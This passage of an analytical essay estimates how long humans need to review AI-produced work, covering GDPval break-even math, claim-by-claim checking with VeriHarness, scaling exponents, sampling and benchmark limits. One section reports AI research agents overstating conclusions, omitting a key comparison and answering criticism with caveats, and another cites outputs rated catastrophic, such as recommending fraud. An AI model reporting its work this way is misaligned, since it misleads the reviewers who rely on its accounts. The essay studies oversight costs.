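The ratio is 27% in all three rows, but the predicted review time for a forty-hour task ranges from less than two hours to more than forty. The 220 tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours, so their individual review times could help distinguish these patterns, but the paper gives only the average.

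### How often the model has to succeed

Patwardhan and colleagues use the two times to estimate whether an expert saves time by trying an AI model first. The expert has the model do the task, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if the result isn't good enough. This takes an average of

M + R + (1 − w) × H

minutes, where M is the model's working time, R the review time, w the share of tasks on which the model succeeds, and H the time the expert needs to do the task. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the professionals, so M is about 4.5 minutes. Its deliverable beat the professional's in 39% of comparisons. The expected time is therefore

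4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

and the expert works 1.12 times as fast as she would alone. Reviewing the results and redoing the failures uses up nearly all of the model's ninetyfold advantage.

The expert breaks even when M + R + (1 − w) × H equals H, which means that

w = (M + R) / H = 113.5 / 404 ≈ 28%.

The model's working time hardly matters here, so the break-even success rate nearly equals the ratio of review time to task time. A model would need to succeed on about 11% of tasks if reviewing took 10% as long as doing the task, and on 51% if it took 50% as long, in which case using GPT-5 would waste time. GPT-4o, which succeeded on 12.5% of tasks, would have slowed the experts down even at the measured review time.

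These scores are from 2025. The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, produced deliverables as good as the professionals' or better in 47.6% of comparisons. Current models should do better, but under the formula, review time limits how much this can help. At a success rate of 70%, the expert would work 1.7 times as fast. With a model that never failed, she would work 3.6 times as fast, because she would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each result. To work faster than that, she would have to review more quickly or review only some of the results.

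The formula counts a deliverable as a failure unless it beats the professional's, which is strict, since a client may be happy with something slightly worse. Other experts reviewed the cases GPT-5 had lost, and their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only those results need redoing, at most 18% of all tasks do (0.61 × 0.29), and the expert works about 2.2 times as fast.

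In another respect, the formula overstates the benefit, because it assumes that the expert recognizes every failure and leaves out the damage from any she misses. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", for results such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If the expert accepts such a result, the formula still counts 404 minutes as saved.

The formula can also allow for several attempts. If the expert keeps asking GPT-5 for new versions until one succeeds, and each has a 39% chance, she needs 113.5 / 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes on average, a 1.39-fold speedup. Patwardhan and colleagues think this underestimates the benefit, since she would improve her instructions and review faster with each attempt. But some tasks are probably beyond the model, and on those each new attempt only adds another review. Success was also less common on longer tasks, which take the most time to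 redo.

### Claims, calculations and omissions

Suppose a client wants to buy a company that has 30 large contracts. He asks a lawyer which of them the other party may cancel if the company changes hands, and how much revenue is at risk. The lawyer spends 40 hours on the question and delivers a short memo that names four contracts, quotes the relevant clause from each and adds up the revenue.

Her colleague can check what the memo states in perhaps an hour. He opens each of the four contracts at the quoted clause, makes sure no later amendment has changed it, compares the revenue figures with the company's accounts, and redoes the addition.

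But the memo may have missed a fifth contract. If it did, the four quotations and the sum are still correct, and nothing in the memo refers to the missing contract. To find the omission, the colleague has to read the other 26 contracts, which takes over 17 hours at 20 pages each and two minutes a page.

The time needed to find omissions therefore depends on how much material the author had to consider, and hardly at all on the report's length. A two-page memo that leaves out the fifth contract is quicker to read than a twenty-page one, but the colleague still has to go through 26 contracts. If he knows the company well, he may notice that a familiar name is missing without checking them all.

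The lawyer can help by adding a table with a row for every contract, including those where she found no relevant clause. Her colleague can then check some of the negative rows. If two of the 26 negative rows are wrong and he reads the contracts for five of them, he has a 35% chance of picking at least one of the two. Reading the five contracts takes more than three hours. This is a poor substitute for reading everything, but if he finds a mistake, he knows he can't rely on the table.

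Research papers take more steps to check. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, describes what a reader must do to find out whether a paper's claims hold. The reader identifies the main claims, finds the evidence for each, and works out which assumptions the argument needs, including unstated ones. The reader then checks whether the evidence supports the claims, judges whether the methods suit the question, and keeps track of limitations that the paper may mention in one place and not account for in another.

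AI-written papers can also contain invented citations. It is usually easy to find out whether a cited work exists, but it takes longer to find the passage that is supposed to support a statement, and longer still to judge whether it does. At roughly ten minutes each, 36 references would take six hours to check. Even then, the reader will notice that an important study is missing only if she knows the field or searches the literature herself.

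### Authors judge AI answers to their own questions

People who have already answered a question themselves are in a good position to see what another answer lacks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave AI agents the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' authors to review what the agents produced. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

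An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each of two questions, with $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The first question was whether changes to a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can control its personality traits separately. The second was how to detect that TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate because new data differ from the old.

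The authors scored the results like conference submissions, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The personality paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. The reviewers rated their confidence in these scores at 4 and 5 out of 5.

The main problem was what the agents concluded from their results. They had supplied code to reproduce every result, so a reviewer who only reran the experiments would have found little to object to. In the TabPFN paper, the agent had tried several warning signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a kind of "proof by example" fallacy.

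Nguyen also noticed a missing comparison. The agent had developed a detector that beat two existing methods, but only on data the agent had altered artificially. On real changes in the data, the detector's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, and the paper didn't give the existing methods' scores there. Even if both figures are correct, they don't show whether the new detector is any better in practice. Nguyen saw this because he knew which comparison the paper needed, and he knew the earlier research well enough to see that the remaining contribution was small.

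The researchers write that they could study only two papers because this kind of review takes days of work by experts on the exact question. Those days don't include the months the reviewers had already spent on the same questions. Each agent, by contrast, spent less than half of the $3,000 it had for model use.

The agents' writing made the papers harder to review. Nguyen found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important", and the reviewer of the personality paper complained that heavy hedging obscured what the agent had done. The researchers had already asked both agents to rewrite their papers to make them easier to read.

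AI reviewers found many of the same faults. The agents repeatedly sent their drafts to another copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance, but its usual verdict of "weak reject" was milder than the experts' verdicts. Its last review of the TabPFN paper included Nguyen's main criticism, that six failed signals don't prove that none can work, but listed it among many minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An external reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognized a good one.

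The experts may have contributed mainly by deciding which faults were fatal, since the AI reviewer had already found many of them. A human reviewer who starts from an AI review could spend less time finding problems, but she would still need to understand the field well enough to rank them.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written both. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers point out that some of them are known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself. They reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw most of the same failures, although this agent did use data with real changes.

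An ordinary conference review takes much less time, but its verdict is less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same papers, and they reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. A company can exploit this to promote its research agent by submitting many papers and mentioning only the accepted ones, a form of the selective reporting that also affects experiments.

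### Checking claim by claim with VeriHarness

An AI model can take over part of this work if it has the source files and clear instructions on what to check. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for reports, spreadsheets and other long deliverables. A model does the same task ten times, and copies of it then check the results without access to a reference answer or the scoring criteria.

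Suppose the task is to state a company's 2025 revenue from its final financial report. Some attempts give 100 million dollars and others give 120 million. One copy of the model, the "disagreement resolver", checks the claims on which the attempts differ. It traces the 100 million to a draft and the 120 million to the final report, so it accepts 120 million. Another copy, the "consensus challenger", checks the claims that all the attempts share. It finds that the report is in euros, although every attempt gives the figure in dollars. A third copy reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it to 120 million euros.

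The system looks for omissions in two ways. When it compares the attempts, it treats a missing item as a different answer. If three of ten memos mention the fifth contract and seven don't, the resolver can settle the disagreement by opening the contract. If all ten leave it out, comparing them won't reveal the omission, so the challenger also checks the original request for requirements that every attempt overlooked, and is instructed to look for supplied documents that none of them opened. A human reviewer could do the same, but she rarely has ten versions of a report to compare.

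Agreement between a model's attempts at a task was weak evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,692 claims in work by Claude Opus 4.8 on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, law and consulting. All ten attempts agreed on 917 of these claims, and 34% of the agreed answers were wrong. At least one attempt was right for 74% of the other 775 claims, but the most common answer was right for only 47%. A reviewer who has a model repeat a task and trusts the most common answer will accept many mistakes.

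The table shows average scores on five sets of tasks, including APEX-Agents. In "Checking without the procedure", the same model had the same files and tools and could correct errors, but didn't have the system's division of labor or its specific instructions.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Most typical of ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
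| Checking without the procedure | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |

AI models do much of the scoring in these tests, which makes the exact numbers less certain. But in SpreadsheetBench 2, a program recalculates each spreadsheet and compares it cell by cell with a correct one. Scores there rose from 27.3 to 32.2 with Gemini and from 30.1 to 34.3 with Claude, so the improvement doesn't depend only on AI scoring.

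The system still missed many of the errors that all ten attempts shared. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed on APEX-Agents, the challenger had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake was in a later step. A person who carefully recalculates a subtotal and then trusts the conclusion would miss the same mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues let the model write its own checking instructions based on past failures, it added a warning that getting the same number again doesn't confirm the answer.

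Choosing the best attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and about three times as much with corrections. These figures exclude the cost of producing the ten attempts. The project spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $40 for every ten, so checking the attempts cost less than producing them.

Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much time their system saves a person, but GDPval's formula gives a rough estimate if the gain carries over to GDPval's tasks. Raising the success rate by 6.4 percentage points would save the expert 0.064 × 404 ≈ 26 minutes per task, because she would have to redo fewer tasks. Cutting her review time by a quarter would save about as much.

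The system might also help with that by delivering a record of the claims it checked, the evidence it found and the questions it couldn't settle. This record can serve as a certificate for individual claims. In the revenue example, a reviewer could open the final report and confirm both the figure and the currency in a minute or two. But the record covers only what the model tried to check. On APEX-Agents, Claude's score was still only 47.5 after the corrections, so a reviewer still has to check the rest.

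### Cheap papers and expensive readers

Ma looks at the same problem for science as a whole. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept many unreliable papers from reaching reviewers. AI has made papers much easier to write without making them comparably easier to check. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, put the cost of a paper by The AI Scientist, an early automated research system, at under $15. At that price, 100 papers would cost under $1,500. If one reviewer spent three hours on each, reviewing them would take 300 hours.

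In October 2025, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting survey articles that hadn't passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to write. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had also generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference.

Ma argues that better AI systems won't be enough to solve this, because careless or dishonest authors can keep using worse ones as long as plausible papers bring rewards. He also argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checker still has to be applied to each paper separately. The second argument is less convincing, because copies of a checker can also work in parallel, and VeriHarness checked work for less than it cost to produce. Machine checking is already affordable, but it misses too much, so people still have to read the papers.

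Ma also blames the form of the paper. An author usually knows which evidence supports which claim and what each step assumes, but much of this gets lost in the prose, so every reader who wants to check the argument has to work it out again. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", a diagram showing how the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions are connected. A reviewer could then examine one claim and its support without reconstructing the whole argument. With a blueprint of the TabPFN paper, a reviewer could quickly see that only a handful of failed attempts support the claim that no internal signal can work.

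If a blueprint takes the author 20 hours to prepare and saves each person who checks the paper two hours, ten people save as much time as the author spent. An influential paper may have that many careful readers. The lawyer's memo has one or two, so a blueprint would be worthwhile only if it took very little time to make. Ma expects AI agents to do much of the preparation, but the reviewer would then have to check that the blueprint matches the paper.

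He acknowledges that nobody has properly tested whether blueprints save time. An author can invent a plausible diagram as easily as a plausible paper, or hide the difficult part of an argument in one large box. Reviewers can check some claims only by repeating the experiment, and a blueprint doesn't help them decide whether a result is new or important.

A blueprint also does little about omissions. The prototype can warn that a claim has no evidence attached, but it can't detect evidence the author never considered. A blueprint of the lawyer's memo would connect each of the four contracts to its clause and look complete, but her colleague would still have to open the other 26 contracts to find the fifth.

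## How review time grows with task length

The scaling exponent α describes how fast review time R grows with task length T:

R = c × T^α,

where c is a constant. Given review times for two task lengths,

α = log(R₂ / R₁) / log(T₂ / T₁).

If a four-hour task takes one hour to review and α is 0, a forty-hour task also takes one hour to review. Review takes 3.2 hours if α is 0.5, ten if α is 1, and about 32 if α is 1.5. Review time grows more slowly than task length if α is below 1, in proportion to it if α equals 1, and faster if α is above 1.

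Several published models of AI-assisted work include a value for α. The models differ mostly because they use different assumed values, not different measured ones.

### Liang's argument for linear growth

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort grows in proportion to the size of a task. Liang treats a task as a series of E small decisions. An AI agent can make the routine ones, but a fixed share are "novel", which means that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. The person's effort has four parts, and Liang makes each of them proportional to E:

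- **Specification.** The person has to say what she wants for each novel decision.
- **Verification.** The output grows with the number of decisions, and a meaningful check covers at least a fixed share of it.
- **Correction.** Small errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so the person has to step in at regular intervals to keep the agent close to the intended course.
- **Decomposition.** The person splits the task into pieces the agent can handle.

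In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel, and each of those takes one unit of effort to specify. Verification takes 0.05 units per decision. The agent gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right, and each error takes two units to correct. A task with 100 decisions then takes 30 units of specification, 5 of verification and 49 of correction, or 84 in total. A task with 1,000 decisions takes 840. Only verification is clearly review time, and it makes up 6% of the effort, so even if Liang is right about total effort, most of the growth in this example is not growth in review time.

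A better agent lowers the total but not the exponent. In another simulation, with a more accurate agent that catches 80% of its own errors, 100 decisions take only 36 units, but 1,000 still take ten times as many. The exponents that Liang fits to simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions lie between 0.999 and 1.004. This result was almost inevitable, because every decision in the simulation takes the same number of units on average, however long the task is. Liang acknowledges this, calling the step from the assumptions to linear growth "essentially bookkeeping".

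Liang also derives that human effort is either proportional to E or constant, with no sublinear regime in between, such as growth with the square root of E. If any of the four parts requires human effort for each decision, the effort for that part grows linearly with E and eventually dominates the total.

This follows only if the cost per decision stays fixed as tasks get longer. Suppose a reviewer inspects 10 of 100 decisions but 100 of 10,000. The share he inspects falls from 10% to 1%, and his effort grows with the square root of E. Whether he can afford to do this depends on what kind of fault he is looking for, and the model contains nothing about that. Liang considers the missing middle the prediction most likely to be wrong, and lists several exceptions:

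- If a machine can check the output, as with a test suite or a Lean proof, verification no longer has to grow with its size.
- If one high-level choice settles many smaller ones, effort could grow slightly more slowly than the task.
- If the agent learns during the task, fewer decisions remain novel. If the chance that a decision is novel falls as 1/t, where t counts the decisions so far, 100 decisions include about 5 novel ones and 1,000 include only 7 or 8. This saves specification, but a reviewer who inspects a fixed share of the output saves nothing.
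- If the goal is complete and measurable, both specification and verification can be constant. Liang's example is a request to spend $10,000 on building an app that earns $100,000 a year. The client only has to look at the revenue, unless she also minds that the app is legally dubious or will collapse after six months. Liang thinks most goals come with such unstated preferences.

For search-heavy tasks, the weakest assumption is that output grows with the number of decisions. A programmer who spends forty hours hunting for the double charge makes hundreds of decisions about which logs to read and which causes to rule out, then delivers a three-line fix. A four-hundred-hour hunt could end in the same three lines. A reviewer who inspects a fixed share of the output has no more to read after the longer hunt, so Liang's argument about verification applies to the invoice module but not to the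 bug fix. It also applies to the bug fix if the reviewer has to inspect a fixed share of the decisions.

Liang also cites studies that fit the model, such as METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. But that figure is an average over 246 tasks, so it doesn't show how human effort changes with task size.

Claims of sublinear growth can also refer to elapsed time. Liang calculates that if a company always chooses the best team size, a task four times as large takes only twice as long to finish, because more people work on it. Their total working time still quadruples.

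### An assumed cap and an assumed power

An informal cost model of AI agents sets oversight at 15% of what a person would cost for the same task, up to a limit of four hours. Review then takes 0.6 hours for a four-hour task and reaches the limit at about 27 hours. Between 4 and 40 hours, α is 0.82. Beyond 40 hours it is 0, so a thousand-hour task also gets a four-hour review. Both the percentage and the limit are assumptions. The limit could describe a manager who never spends more than half a day on a review, but it isn't evidence that half a day is enough.

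The opposite assumption appears in a study of how AI systems might discover new knowledge by generating candidates, verifying them and retraining on the ones that pass. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, suggest that verifying a candidate of length ℓ could cost

τ₀ × ℓ^β, with β ≥ 1,

where τ₀ is a base cost. With β = 1.5, a candidate ten times as long costs 32 times as much to verify. They offer this as a stylized example and neither derive nor measure β. The verifier may also be a proof checker or a laboratory experiment, so the cost need not be human time.

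Avestimehr and colleagues do derive another result in NOVA, which may matter more for long tasks. The verifier has to become stricter as correct new results become rarer. Suppose that 90% of candidates are wrong, 1% are new and correct, and the rest repeat earlier results. If the verifier accepts every correct candidate and at most 10% of newly accepted results may be wrong, it can accept only 0.12% of the wrong candidates. If just 0.1% of candidates are new and correct, the limit drops to 0.012%.

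The extra work this takes depends on how quickly more checking reduces mistakes. If doubling the checking effort halves the share of wrong candidates that get through, each candidate now needs ten times as much checking, whatever its length. AI agents tend to succeed less often on longer tasks, so reviewers may need more time per result for this reason alone.

### From task length to output to reading time

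The power in NOVA applies to the length of the output, while α describes growth with the length of the task. To connect the two, suppose that output size L grows as a power γ of task length, and reading time as a power β of output size:

L = a × T^γ

R = b × L^β = b × a^β × T^(βγ)

The scaling exponent α is therefore β times γ. For search-heavy tasks, γ is close to 0 because a longer search doesn't lead to a longer result, so reading time hardly grows, whatever β is. If output grows in proportion to task length, γ is 1 and α equals β.

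In SWE-bench Verified, the average patch becomes 3.6 times as long when the estimated task length quadruples, so γ is roughly 0.92, at least for short tasks.

β is 1 if the reviewer reads every line once at a constant speed, and higher if they also have to compare distant parts. A module with 20 functions has 190 pairs of functions, and one with 200 has 19,900, so β would be close to 2 if the reviewer had to consider every pair. But if each function depends on only three others, the number of connections grows from 60 to 600, and β stays at 1. Narrow interfaces between a module's parts therefore lower β, which matters more the longer the module is.

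Even where length predicts how review time grows, it is a poor guide to how long a review takes. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that evaluation time can't be inferred from an output's length, because it depends on how new the contribution is, what evidence is available, how much the researcher knows, and what happens if the output is wrong. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) links the ability to verify to the reviewer's experience and how long feedback takes. For Wei's diet of bison and broccoli, feedback is very slow. An exponent of 0 would mean that every proposal of this kind takes equally long to check, but that could still be ten years.

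### Context and the search record

Reading the result is only part of a review. A fuller formula is

R = K + b × L^β + s × S,

where K is the time needed to understand the context, S is the time the worker spent searching, and s is the reviewer's reading time per hour of search. With a good certificate, s can be 0. If the reviewer has to read the whole search record, s is perhaps one-eighth, as for the engineer who spent 24 minutes on each training change while the reviewer needed three.

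The table uses that value, an invented figure of one hour to get context on each task, and 15 minutes of reading for each hour spent on a module. This reading rate matches ten hours for 2,000 lines. The table leaves out the few seconds needed to read a short fix.

| Hours of review | 4-hour task | 40-hour task | 400-hour task | α from 4 to 40 | α from 40 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short fix with a certificate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
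| Short fix, reviewer reads the search record | 1.5 | 6 | 51 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Module, reviewer reads every line | 2 | 11 | 101 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

For a short fix, a certificate changes the exponent relating review time to task length, as well as the amount of review work. It saves only half an hour on a four-hour task, which might not be worth the author's effort, but more than a working week on a 400-hour task.

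The fixed hour of context makes review time seem to grow more slowly on short tasks than it does on long ones. Someone who measured module reviews only at 4 and 40 hours would find an exponent of 0.74 and predict about 60 hours of review for a 400-hour module, while the formula gives 101. The time needed for context may not be fixed, since a longer task often affects more of the surrounding system.

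*Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a model of labor demand, assumes that each result needs a fixed amount of human checking, apart from a share that machines can handle. Total review time then depends on the number of results rather than their length. If each result takes an hour to check, 400 hours of work takes 100 hours to review when split into a hundred four-hour tasks, but ten hours when split into ten forty-hour tasks. A company that believed this would ask its agents for the largest possible pieces of work, but in artifact-heavy tasks, a large piece takes much longer than an hour to read.

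### Reviewing failed attempts

All these formulas give the time for one review. Reviewers also spend time on failed results that nobody can use, so the review time per accepted result is longer than that.

A later version of the informal cost model drops the four-hour limit and sets review at 20% of task length for every attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its forty-hour tasks. Under the model's success curve, the agent has a 16% chance of succeeding at a 160-hour task. It needs an average of 2 attempts at the shorter task and 6.2 at the longer one. The reviewer therefore spends 0.2 × 40 × 2 = 16 hours on the shorter task and 0.2 × 160 × 6.2 ≈ 200 hours on the longer one. A person could do the longer task in 160 hours.

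Each review still takes a fixed 20% of task length, so α is 1 for a single attempt but about 1.8 for an accepted result. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that attempts are independent and that a failed one takes as long to review as a successful one. A reviewer can often reject a bad result after a few minutes, or repair it instead of starting over. But if agents take on tasks near the limit of their ability, failures could easily affect review time more than the length of the output does.

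### How the mix of tasks changes the answer

A company's average review time also depends on which tasks it has. In this invented example, reviewing a search-heavy task always takes half an hour, while reviewing an artifact-heavy task takes a quarter as long as the task itself, or one hour for a four-hour task and ten hours for a forty-hour one.

If half the tasks are artifact-heavy at both lengths, the average review takes (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 hours for four-hour tasks and (0.5 + 10) / 2 = 5.25 hours for forty-hour tasks. That is seven times as long for tasks ten times as long, so α is about 0.85. The other rows change only the mix:

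| Artifact-heavy share at 4 hours | Artifact-heavy share at 40 hours | Average review at 4 hours | Average review at 40 hours | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 hours | 5.25 hours | 0.85 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.6 hours | 8.1 hours | 1.13 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.9 hours | 2.4 hours | 0.43 |

In the second row, review time grows faster than linearly with task length, although it doesn't for any single kind of task. Two companies could therefore report opposite findings about review time even if they took equally long to review each task. It isn't obvious which row is most realistic, because long software projects usually produce a lot of code, but long searches for an intermittent bug or a short proof don't.

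With a fixed mix, the exponent α also rises as tasks get longer. If half of the 400-hour tasks are artifact-heavy too, the average review at that length takes 50.25 hours, and α between 40 and 400 hours is 0.98. At 400 hours, the artifact-heavy tasks account for nearly all of the average review time.

The estimate of α also depends on how review times are averaged. A common method fits a straight line to the logarithms of individual review times, which gives less weight to the longest reviews. This method gives 0.5 instead of 0.85 in the first row and 0.98 instead of 1.13 in the second, so growth in the second row looks slightly sublinear. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a similar problem in studies of how much time AI saves. In one constructed example, a tool makes the typical task 10.5% slower but reduces total working time by 10.4%, because it helps most with long tasks.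 A company deciding how many reviewers to hire needs the ordinary average.

### How long a reviewer chooses to look

So far, the reviewer has read as much as the task required. Lijo's model of checking allows her to stop when more checking isn't worth the time. It treats checking as a search for one possible defect. If q is the probability that a defect is present, s the average number of minutes needed to find it, and d the number of minutes saved by catching it now instead of later, the best checking time is

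V = s × ln(q × d / s),

or zero if q × d is less than s. The length of the output doesn't appear in the formula, but it can affect all three quantities. In Lijo's main example, s is 5 minutes and d is 590. With a 10% chance of a defect, the reviewer should check for about 12 minutes, and 0.85% of results will go out with an undetected defect.

The other rows of this table show what the formula gives for a result ten times as long, under different assumptions about what else changes:

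| | Best checking time | Results with an undetected defect |
|---|---|---|
| Original result | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| Defect takes ten times as long to find | 8 minutes | 8.5% |
| It also costs ten times as much if missed | 123 minutes | 0.85% |
| The chance of a defect also rises from 10% to 65% | 217 minutes | 0.85% |

The 65% is the chance that at least one of ten sections has a defect, if each has a 10% chance of having one. This stretches the model a little, since it assumes that only one defect matters.

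In the second row, the reviewer spends less time on the longer result because finding the defect would take more time than it is worth. As a result, ten times as many defects get through. The exponent is slightly negative in this row, exactly 1 in the third and about 1.25 in the fourth. A company whose review times stay constant as tasks get longer therefore can't conclude that long results are easy to check, because its reviewers may be giving up earlier.

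Reviewers may also trust the author too much. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When the reviewer's instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, none did. The experiment isn't direct evidence about human reviewers, but it shows how review can become much faster without the work being any easier to check.

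### Sampling

A reviewer who can't read a whole artifact can read a random sample of it. Suppose he divides a long report into separate claims, and 2% of them are wrong. The chance that a random claim is correct is 0.98, so the chance that n random claims are all correct is about 0.98^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, he needs 0.98^n to be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3.

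The reviewer has to check a sample of 149 claims, whether the report contains 10,000 claims or a million. At two minutes a claim, the sample takes about five hours, while checking all 10,000 would take 333 hours. So review time for long artifacts doesn't have to grow with length if the reviewer only wants to know whether errors are common.

Lijo uses the same formula to calculate when people can stop checking a model's work. In the example above, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective. To be 95% confident that a model's defect rate is that low, a company has to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects.

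Sampling is nearly useless for finding a rare fault. If exactly one of 10,000 claims is wrong, a sample of 149 has a 1.5% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the reviewer has to check 9,500 claims, or 19,000 if the artifact is twice as long, so review time again grows linearly with length.

A fault in the relation between two parts, such as the rounding mistake in the invoice module, is even harder to find, because a reviewer whose sample includes one part will usually not see the other. A random sample of 149 functions out of 10,000 includes both members of a given pair about 0.02% of the time.

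How fast review time grows also depends on whether the reviewer needs to limit the rate of errors or their total number. A reviewer who needs to limit the rate can keep the sample the same size as reports get longer, but limiting the number requires a sample that grows in proportion to the report. For example, an error rate of 2% means 20 wrong claims in a report of 1,000 claims and 200 in a report of 10,000. If the client can accept about 20 errors regardless of length, the tolerable rate for the longer report is 0.2%, and the sample has to grow to about 1,500 claims.

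The calculation also assumes that he recognizes every error he looks at. If he notices only 60% of them, he needs to check 249 claims instead of 149. This makes the review longer but doesn't change how review time grows with task length.

### Why scored benchmarks are a poor guide

Benchmarks, the collections of tasks used to test AI systems, are a poor source of data on review time even though they come with task lengths, because their makers prefer tasks that a program can score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, compares results from nine benchmarks, including mathematics contests, programming problems and the use of ordinary computer software. METR expects all benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, partly because their tasks are "nearly always cheap to run and score". That also makes it easy to train AI systems on similar tasks.

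This selection removes much of the work that takes long to review. Suppose that in the invented company, a program can score the search-heavy tasks but not the artifact-heavy ones. A benchmark made from the scorable tasks would correctly show half an hour of review for those tasks at every length, while the company's average across all tasks rises from 0.75 to 5.25 hours as tasks get longer.

METR doesn't know whether real tasks are harder than benchmark tasks by a constant factor or whether AI systems also improve at them at a different rate. The same question arises for review time. If real tasks always took five times as long to review as benchmark tasks, the exponent measured on a benchmark would still be right, but it would be too low if quick checks become rarer as tasks get longer. That seems likely, because a long task usually has more requirements to specify before a program can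 score it.

Task lengths in benchmarks are also often rough. In METR's collection at the time, about 24 of 170 tasks had estimated lengths because nobody had completed them successfully. A METR researcher estimated the times for one set of contest problems from the length of the exam and his own experience of taking it. Errors in task length make review time appear to grow more slowly with task length than it does. Suppose half of the tasks really take four hours and half take forty, review time is exactly proportional to task length, and the estimated lengths are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of review time and estimated length would then give an exponent of about 0.73 instead of 1.

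Convenient substitutes for task length can be worse predictors. METR found that the length of a video poorly predicts how hard it is for an AI system to answer questions about it, probably because a question about a long video doesn't take many more steps to answer than one about a short video. The price of a freelance programming job also poorly predicted whether OpenAI's model o1 could do it. The number of lines in a code change might predict review time just as poorly.

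### Data for a real estimate

To estimate α, researchers would need to measure at least the size of each task's output, the time the worker spent searching, and the minutes a person spent reviewing. If they also measured task length, they could estimate γ and β separately and test whether search time adds to review time when the output stays the same size. They should also record whether the reviewer received a certificate and how well he knew the material.

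Review time alone could be misleading. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. To tell a fast review from a careless one, someone else has to audit the accepted results without knowing how they were produced. Lijo recommends that any study of time saved include such audits and report how long people spent checking.

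The study would also have to be fairly large. Suppose researchers time the reviews of 50 four-hour tasks and 50 forty-hour tasks, and individual reviews typically differ from the trend by a factor of three. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent α would then extend about 0.19 on either side of the estimate. That is precise enough to rule out constant review time if growth is really linear, but not to distinguish an exponent of 0.85 from 1.

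Some studies have part of the data needed to measure how review time grows with task length. SWE-bench Verified lacks review times, and the records of the company that doubled its output lack reading times. METR asked its maintainers to time their reviews, but only for small changes. The individual grading times behind GDPval's 27% average would probably be the most useful because they cover the widest range of task lengths.
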